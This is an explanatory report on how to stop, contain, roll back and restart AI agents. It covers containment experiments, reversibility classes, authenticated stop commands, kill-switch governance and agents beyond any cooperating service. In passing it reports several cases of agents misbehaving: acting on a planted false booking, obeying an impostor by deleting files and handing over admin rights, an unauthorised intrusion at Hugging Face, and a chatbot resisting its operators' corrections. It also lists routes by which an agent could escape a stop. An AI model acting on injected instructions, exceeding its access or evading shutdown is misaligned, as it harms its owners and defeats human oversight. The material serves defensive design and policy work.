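A useful definition of a safe state for an agent has to cover its work as well as the program. Each piece of work should be either complete or reversed, and somebody should have taken over any duty that other people depend on. An agent that monitors patients' alarms may have no half-finished work, but stopping it is unsafe until a nurse is watching the alarms. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system is interrupted.

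Some systems reach a safe state by default. Plant engineers commonly design protective equipment so that a loss of power moves the process towards safety. Similarly, a database transaction makes a group of changes permanent together or not at all. If the agent had moved the customer records in a single transaction, killing its program would have left the old table intact. But a transaction normally covers one database, and an agent's work often spans several companies' services.

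### Containing only the affected agents

To avoid stopping healthy agents along with faulty ones, Zhan and colleagues built Airlock, which halts only what a fault has reached:

1. On each computer, a local program handles all messages between agents and all their outside actions. It records what each agent read and holds the credentials for outside devices, so agents can't bypass it.
2. A central coordinator combines these records into a graph of which outputs influenced which agents.
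3. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator traces it forward to every agent that has used it, directly or through another agent.
4. The coordinator then blocks the affected part. *Full quarantine* pauses every affected agent and holds its messages and pending actions. The *optimized cut* instead finds the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps the fault away from protected actions, and counts only blocks that can arrive in time.

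Agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, so the optimized cut first puts temporary blocks around the fault. It lifts the unnecessary ones only after the computers involved confirm that the fault is contained.

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock with language-model agents that prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. They planted a false booking, and the model that read it acted on it every time. In 20 runs without containment, using Gemma 4 and three commercial models, the agents carried out 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either form of Airlock, full quarantine or the optimized cut, they carried out none in any of the six combinations of models tested. When the false booking reached the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The optimized cut blocked the lamps and announcements but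 let the assistant keep talking, and the assistant answered five of the six questions correctly.

A second experiment used scripted workers instead of models, so that every control faced the same plan and the same fault:

| Control | Runs without a faulty protected action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
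| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The optimized cut is not always worth its complexity. In a larger set of ordinary workflows, the two forms of Airlock did not differ significantly in how much work they preserved, and quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages. But when affected agents kept starting new tasks and actions, the cut preserved all the healthy work, while quarantine preserved 54 percent.

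These results depend on the alert naming the true source of the fault, as it did in the main comparisons. When the alert named only a later symptom and the optimized cut started from there, 3 of 12 runs were not clean, because the fault had also spread along branches that the symptom did not reveal. Airlock also failed at a larger scale. With 63 agents, records reached the coordinator tens of seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean, though the coordinator did not wrongly report containment in any of the 22. Airlock is designed for agents that may malfunction or follow planted instructions but do not deliberately attack Airlock.

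Airlock does not reverse actions that have already taken effect or clean the agents' memories. In the smart home with the bad schedule, it protected the lamps after a late alert, but the schedule was already in the assistant's shared memory, and none of the assistant's later answers was correct.

### Restoring a saved state

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state from the state of the world. An operator can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but whether anyone can reverse the agent's effects on the world depends on what it did.

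*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent making the repair already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

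They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a more serious class. The exact share is uncertain, but a deployer can't assume that most changes can be undone.

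Restoring even a perfect backup can erase work that people have done since it was made. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests with a later edit, restoring the whole saved file erased that edit. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In another test, a colleague added a change to a software project after the agent had added its own. The usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and kept the agent's.

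### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out the classic method in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about database jobs that run too long to be a single transaction. They divide the job into smaller transactions, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, and give each one that may need undoing a compensating transaction, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

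*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

Suppose an agent reserves money in a budget, orders a part and books a technician to fit it. If the booking fails, the system cancels the order and then releases the money. It undoes the steps in reverse because releasing the money first would let somebody else spend it while the part was still on order.

Other parties can see a saga's intermediate steps, so the parts supplier may start packing the order before the cancellation arrives, and may charge a fee. A compensation can also fail, so the system has to record which ones have succeeded and retry the rest. The deployer should prepare each compensation before the agent takes the step, because the compensation may need information that the step destroys, such as a supplier's old bank details.

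*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that both returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs compensating actions for external effects that have already occurred. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a preview that marks the effects the software can't compensate for, so that a person who clicks "undo" doesn't assume everything will be restored.

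### Delays and limits on irreversible actions

A deployer can also make harmful actions easier to undo by delaying when they become final. Perez suggests holding transfers before settlement, keeping deleted data recoverable, and delaying the release of messages. At the invoice company, a two-hour hold on outgoing email would have let the administrator delete all 40 messages instead of 31. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as it would be for a hospital's urgent drug order.

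If an action can't be made reversible, the remaining protection is to check it before it runs. *POLAR* (2026) scores each tool call by how well another call could reverse it. The score is lower the more would be lost in the reversal, and an irreversible call scores zero. The software rejects calls that score below a threshold. *Parallax* (2026) saves the earlier state before any destructive action on the deployer's own systems and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside those systems.

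Approval rules can interrupt most of an agent's tasks. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing ordinary tasks. Their software would have required a person's approval before any action that was compensable or worse, and before the agent sent anything to an unapproved destination after reading data. Of 770 tasks that the agent had originally completed, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. People who face that many requests may start approving them without reading. A deployer could reduce the number by setting a spending limit for compensable actions and reserving individual approval for irreversible ones.

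### Who decides on a rollback and who pays

Many repairs need another company's help. Chan and colleagues propose rollback infrastructure, which would include the means to void an agent's action and a way to request that it be voided. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. The administrator of a channel between agents could withdraw a message that was spreading malicious instructions from one agent to the next.

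Companies may resist having to reverse transactions. An online shop, for example, can't predict its sales if customers' agents keep cancelling orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

They treat when to undo an action as a separate question from how to undo it, but one of their examples suggests an answer. Two users could agree in advance that a deal between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. A neutral judge of this kind seems necessary, because a company that could cancel purchases on its own word might blame its agent for any purchase it regretted.

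Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless, because they have less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if someone else covers the losses. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of each loss. That would leave part of the loss with the user, who is best able to supervise the agent. Insurance would not help with effects that payment can't reverse, such as an injury caused by a robot.

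### What the invoice company can repair

By the afternoon, the invoice company knows that its agent has stopped. It can now sort the agent's effects:

| Effect | Class | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of invoices 311 and 312 | Reversible, because nobody has paid them | Withdraws both approvals and checks the invoices by hand |
| One supplier's new bank details | Reversible, because the log holds the old ones | Restores that one entry, after checking for later edits |
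| Payment P-204, if it settled | Compensable if the recipient cooperates | Asks for the money back or deducts it from the next bill |
| Wrong statements in the nine sent emails | Compensable | Sends corrections |
| Confidential information in those emails | Final | Tells the people affected |
| Earlier payments by the nightly script | Compensable at best | Checks every payment and reclaims the wrong ones |

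The script in the last row is easy to overlook. The agent scheduled it nine days earlier, so it had already run nine times before anyone shut off the model.

An action can move from one of these classes to another while the company works. The change to the bank details is reversible only until somebody pays that supplier. If the money then goes to a thief who withdraws it, the loss is probably final. The company should therefore correct the bank details before it writes to the nine suppliers.

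### Starting the agent again

When the company stops the agent, it needs to save what a safe restart requires: the task history, the activity log with the outcome of every request, the versions of the model and the program, and the stop order with the reason for it. Perez would also keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them, and test that they can be restored.

Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make it repeat actions, because its restored history doesn't include what it did afterwards. If the invoice agent were restored to its 10:00 history, it would have no record of requesting payment P-204 and could request it again. When Zhan and colleagues returned LangGraph workflows to a checkpoint, the agents repeated 25 outside actions. Waghmare and Sufi cite a design called ACRFence, which keeps a record outside the checkpoint of irreversible effects and uses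 it to restrict retries. The company can also guard against repeated payments by comparing its log with the bank's records before the restart. If each payment had a fixed reference, like SoundGate's keys, a bank that checks for duplicates could also refuse the second request.

Undoing an agent's work can also restore too much, including any malicious instruction that caused the trouble. But removing everything that touched a fault can be excessive. Zhan and colleagues observed three coding agents that shared a message board. One of the agents received an outdated document three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 messages as affected, because it tracks what an agent has read, not whether the reading changed what the agent wrote. It also did not clear the incident when an agent read the faulty text to repair it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to confirm that repaired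 material is safe to use.

Someone also has to decide whether the agent may run again. Perez argues that an official order to stop an agent should state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met, and finds that no existing law does this. Anthropic followed such a process after withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, though no law required it. The company trained a filter against the method that had bypassed the models' safeguards, the government checked the filter, and access returned in stages.

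The invoice company can follow the same pattern. An engineer who understands what went wrong and the manager responsible for payments could approve the restart together. The agent should have no say in the decision, and the team waiting for its bills to be paid should not make it alone. The company would then issue new credentials under a new authority number and let the agent read bills without paying them. After a few days of correct results, it could let the agent make payments that are individually approved, and later make small payments without approval.

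## Who controls each stop, and agents that no stop reaches

The invoice company could stop its agent in one working day because it controlled most of what the agent used and needed outside help only from its bank.

Many deployers control less than this. They may rent the server, use an agent that another company built, and let that agent pass work to other agents. And if the deployer is a criminal or nobody knows who they are, the party with the most control over the agent won't help stop it.

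### Who can stop which part

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term *intervention owner* for whoever has technical control of a particular switch. For an agent like the one at the invoice company, there are several:

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's use of that provider's models | The agent program, a backup model elsewhere, requests already made |
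| Deployer | The agent program, jobs on its own machines, access that it granted | Actions that other companies have already accepted |
| Cloud operator | The rented server that the program runs on | A copy of the program on another company's server |
| Bank or other service | New requests to that service, and some pending ones | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Company running a hired agent | That agent | The agent that hired it |

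The deployer comes closest to being able to stop everything. For an ordinary office agent, the problem is often reaching the right person at the deployer quickly. Perez worries more about cases where the person who notices the danger can't act on it. In one scenario, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system.

Legal authority is also divided, and it often lies with someone who has no technical means of stopping the agent. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain binding stop requirements, and none of the forty provides for a halt at several of the six sites at once. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a means of stopping them, but gives no public authority the power to use it. Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk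 system takes over the provider's duties, even though the other firm may still run the model.

When no single party can stop the whole agent, several parties have to cooperate. Perez cites the precedent of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage web addresses. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

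### What stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database is the main evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, and who does it. Perez used 80 incidents from the May 2026 database to develop the questions, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. The questions were whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

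In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop came from:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

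The technical cutoff, the closest of these stops to a kill switch, was the least common. Most stops happened because an organisation decided to act.

Perez classed none of the 972 unstopped systems as impossible to stop. In 340 cases, somebody already had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In another 506, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was missing, and in the remaining 126, somebody would first have had to build the necessary technology.

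For agentic systems, the pattern reversed. In 35 agentic cases a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. Perez concludes from this that agents mostly lack the technical means of stopping. But Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Perez's examples of a technical gap are a Tesla that failed to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky and a security robot that ran into a small child. Neither could detect the hazard in time. A company that wants to stop an invoice agent usually lacks something else, such as a complete list of the agent's credentials, so the study provides little evidence about office software.

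Some kind of stop, including technical cutoffs, occurred in 32 percent of the incidents with agentic systems, compared with 18 percent of those with non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether the difference arises because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. Perez found only two cases of resistance in the whole set: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the Grok chatbot, which kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

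The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, these results are 0.46 and 0.32. This scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled the disagreements by fixed rules, but wrote the final rules after both models had finished and after looking at a preview of 200 incidents.

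Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez picked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the classification of five. The models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, which weakens the comparison between agentic and other systems. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and that split depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

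It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that docked its robots within days of the collision does not count. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian does. A stricter or looser reading of the rules would change the 80 percent figure, though probably not the finding that most harmful systems kept running.

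### Agreeing on a stop in advance

Perez proposes that the law require every party that controls a site to keep a working way to stop agents there and to use it when ordered. A public agency could issue emergency orders to cloud operators, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests. Each order would have to name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it.

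Such an order is of little use if its recipients have never discussed how to carry it out. Perez therefore wants an interruption plan in place before an agent starts work, one that binds every party whose cooperation a stop would need. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions the plan could answer, including which mechanism would end the incident with the least disruption, who owns it, how to contact them, and how to confirm that it worked. For the invoice company, the plan might contain the bank's emergency number, the names of the employees whose orders the bank will accept, and the bank's promise to report the state of any pending payment within an hour.

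An agent that can hire other agents during a task may bring in companies that never signed the plan. The deployer can restrict the agent to services that have signed, which makes it less useful, or accept gaps in the plan. A binding duty would also cost money, and a small company may have little power to get promises from a large bank or model provider. That is an argument for putting the duty in law, as Perez does, instead of leaving each deployer to negotiate.

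The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's ten principles include interruptibility and others that a stop relies on, such as traceable identity and auditability. It divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community because "no single actor controls the full stack". Where an agent delegates to sub-agents or works across several organisations, the report recommends that whoever runs the coordinating software keep oversight of the whole chain.

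The breadth of support for the Consensus matters, since its contributors include people from competing companies and from both the United States and China. But the Consensus is not binding, and it leaves the retirement of agents to future research. Retirement here means revoking agents' credentials, ending their sub-agents and background tasks, releasing their cloud resources and preserving the evidence. An operator has to do nearly all of this to stop an agent completely.

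*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from many cooperating agents instead of one powerful system. It proposes a controlled market in which agents trade services. Authorised overseers could stop a single action or a whole agent, and the market would track every sub-process an agent had started or delegated, so that a stop could reach those too. The paper also calls for a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to have been unnecessary.

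Some of these stops would be automatic. For example, if agents suddenly traded much faster than usual, the market could slow the agents responsible or, in a serious case, pause everything inessential. But the tracking works only inside the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and that every channel to it is also a way for harm to escape.

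Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that software should be able to check and withdraw an agent's legal authority. Their design registers each agent to an identified person or organisation and ties it to a "smart legal instrument", such as a contract written so that a program can apply it. The program checks the agent's acts against the instrument as the agent works. Revoking the agent ends its legal authority, which they call a "legal kill switch".

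If the invoice company revokes its agent's authority at 10:06 and a supplier accepts an order from the agent at 10:20, the record would help show whether the order binds the company, a question that a technical stop leaves open. The record would not recall the order. A supplier that doesn't consult the register may still accept it, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the limits of their design.

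### How to authenticate a stop command

If anyone can forge a stop command, an attacker can use it against the agent's owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, one agent obeyed a stranger who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. Perez recounts that the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

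The owner could have recovered from the shutdown alone with little more than a restart. The deletion and the handover were much worse. A stop command should therefore only be able to stop an agent, so that someone who forges one can interrupt the agent but not take it over.

At the invoice company, a properly authenticated stop could work like this:

1. An authorised employee writes an order that gives the agent's identifier, what to stop, the time and a number that no earlier order has used. The employee signs it with a private key.
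2. A control program outside the agent checks the signature against the employee's public key.
3. It checks whether this employee may give this order. An accountant might be allowed to pause payments, while only an engineer or a manager may end the program.
4. It rejects an order that is too old or whose number it has seen before. Otherwise, somebody could copy a genuine order and send it again after the company had restarted the agent.
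5. It carries out the order through its own access to the agent program and the token issuer, and records the result.

The agent's model takes no part in any of these steps. Perez argues that the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command applies to it, or to disable whatever enforces the command. Perez also points out that spreading stops across many sites gives an impostor more targets.

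A signature proves only that somebody used the right key, so the company has to be able to replace a stolen one. More than one person should hold their own key, because if the only authorised manager is on a flight when the agent goes wrong, authentication delays the stop.

Some equipment is better with a stop that requires no authentication. Perez proposes that any physical device an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual switch that anyone present can use. With such a switch, a child in the kitchen could turn off the oven.

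### The risk of stopping too easily and the risk of stopping too late

Washington's transit authority once kept the emergency buttons on its escalators inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Perez uses the case to show that making even a simple stop easier to find reduces delay but raises the risk of misuse.

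A mistaken or malicious stop of an AI system can affect a great many people. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast cutting off a single chip with cutting off a whole data centre. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. In June 2026, the American government issued an order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A government with a permanent power of this kind might also use it to punish a company or silence a critic. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

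Delay can be just as harmful. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a person's investments faster than the person can read the confirmations, and no committee could meet in time to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated systems may need the authority to stop agents because people react too slowly.

The two risks can be balanced differently for each stop. A company can make it easy to pause one agent for ten minutes, and let monitoring software do so without approval, because a mistaken pause loses only ten minutes of work. This doesn't apply to work that is dangerous to interrupt even briefly, such as monitoring patients' alarms. Ending the task could require an authorised employee. Cutting off a model that thousands of companies use should require much stronger evidence and a quick way to appeal.

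There is some evidence that people use a stop they can easily reach. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements of agent use, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Agents outside the cooperating services

Every method described so far relies on cooperation from a deployer who registers the agent, a provider who answers the phone or a service that checks a token. For some agents, one or more of these is missing.

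**Agents on downloadable models.** If a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no model provider can shut it off, and the person can remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, so the problem also applies to capable models. Blycha and colleagues add that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, in which case shutting down one computer might not be enough to stop an agent.

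Such an agent still needs other people's services to do most things. It can write a payment request on its own computer, but only a bank can make the payment. If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud operator can shut the server down. If it runs on a home computer, the internet provider can disconnect that computer. Either company first has to find out which machine the agent is running on.

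**Agents with stolen or unregistered accounts.** An agent using a stolen account looks like a legitimate customer to the service. The real owner or the service can block the account, but only after somebody notices the misuse. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion by OpenAI's agents and ended it without knowing whose agents they were. An account opened under a false name is harder to catch because it has no real owner who might complain. The service can limit what new accounts may do and check identities before allowing sensitive actions.

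Blycha and colleagues would go further and make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, with organisations admitting only registered agents. That would shut out unregistered agents that are open about being agents, but not one that successfully poses as a person.

**Agents that hold their own cryptographic keys.** No company issues the key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, so if an agent holds one, nobody can revoke it the way a bank can cancel a key it issued. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature. A deployer with a copy of the key can try to move the money before the agent does, but this is a poor substitute for revoking the key. It is better to set up the wallet beforehand so that large transfers need a second signature from a person.

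The agent also needs someone to accept its money. An exchange can refuse to convert it, and a cloud operator can refuse to rent the agent a server. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before they take on high-risk tasks, and lose it if they cause harm. This would give a market some leverage over an agent whose keys nobody can control, but only if the agent seeks to take part in that market.

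Some services never check whether a token has been revoked, so they go on accepting an agent's token even if the agent is registered and its deployer wants to stop it. If the token has an expiry time, the deployer can wait for it to expire. If not, the deployer can close the account at that service or block the agent's server from connecting to the service. The block fails if the agent has a copy of the token somewhere else. An intermediary avoids the problem by holding the service's real key so that the agent never has it.

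These gaps can occur together. An agent running on a downloadable model might pay for a server with its own cryptocurrency, under a stolen name. It would then depend on a cloud operator that did little to check its customers, and that operator would be best placed to stop it.

### Off-switches in chips

A control built into processors could stop agents that use downloadable models, because even a model without a provider needs processors to run. Perez cites several proposals for such controls, including Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Under the renewable authorisations described earlier, a manufacturer or regulator stops a chip by not renewing its licence, without having to send the agent a message or get its owner's consent.

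This is a lease like those for tokens, and it has the same weakness. If the renewal service fails for longer than the licence lasts, every chip that depends on it stops, including those in hospitals. The authority also needs to know which chips the agent is using, or it will shut down other people's work. Perez notes that the value of the scheme depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and what evidence they use. Whoever holds that power could turn off the chips of a competitor or a political opponent.

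These designs are still proposals, and processors without such a control would keep working. Smaller models also run on ordinary computers, which the schemes for specialised AI chips would not cover. A chip off-switch could therefore be most effective against agents that need a lot of computing power.

### Whether kill switches can contain an incident

Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, sums up the sceptical view as "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Bill Gates has also called a kill switch "not enough" and is more immediately worried about people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. As that title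 suggests, a national switch can't reach systems in other countries.

Sceptics have a good case against relying on one switch. People who deliberately misuse an agent have no reason to register it, and they can choose a model that no provider controls. A fast agent may finish its task before anybody reacts. A company that believes its switch will work may also take fewer precautions, such as limiting what the agent can do.

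But most of this is an argument for having several kinds of stop. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents need different stops. If an attacker uses a commercial model, the provider can block the account or the network address. If an agent has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together, and a more disruptive stop may be justified. The containment that Smith prefers also includes a kind of stop. When Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access, it stopped the agents from doing anything more on its systems, although they could still have attacked somebody else.

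The sceptics' argument is also weaker for accidents than for attacks. The invoice company wants its agent to stop, and so do its bank and its model provider. They can register the agent, limit its credentials and agree on a plan, and these steps are still useful even if a criminal would refuse to take them. Someone still has to decide to use the stop. In the 340 incidents where Perez found that a stop was available but unused, a better switch might not have helped.
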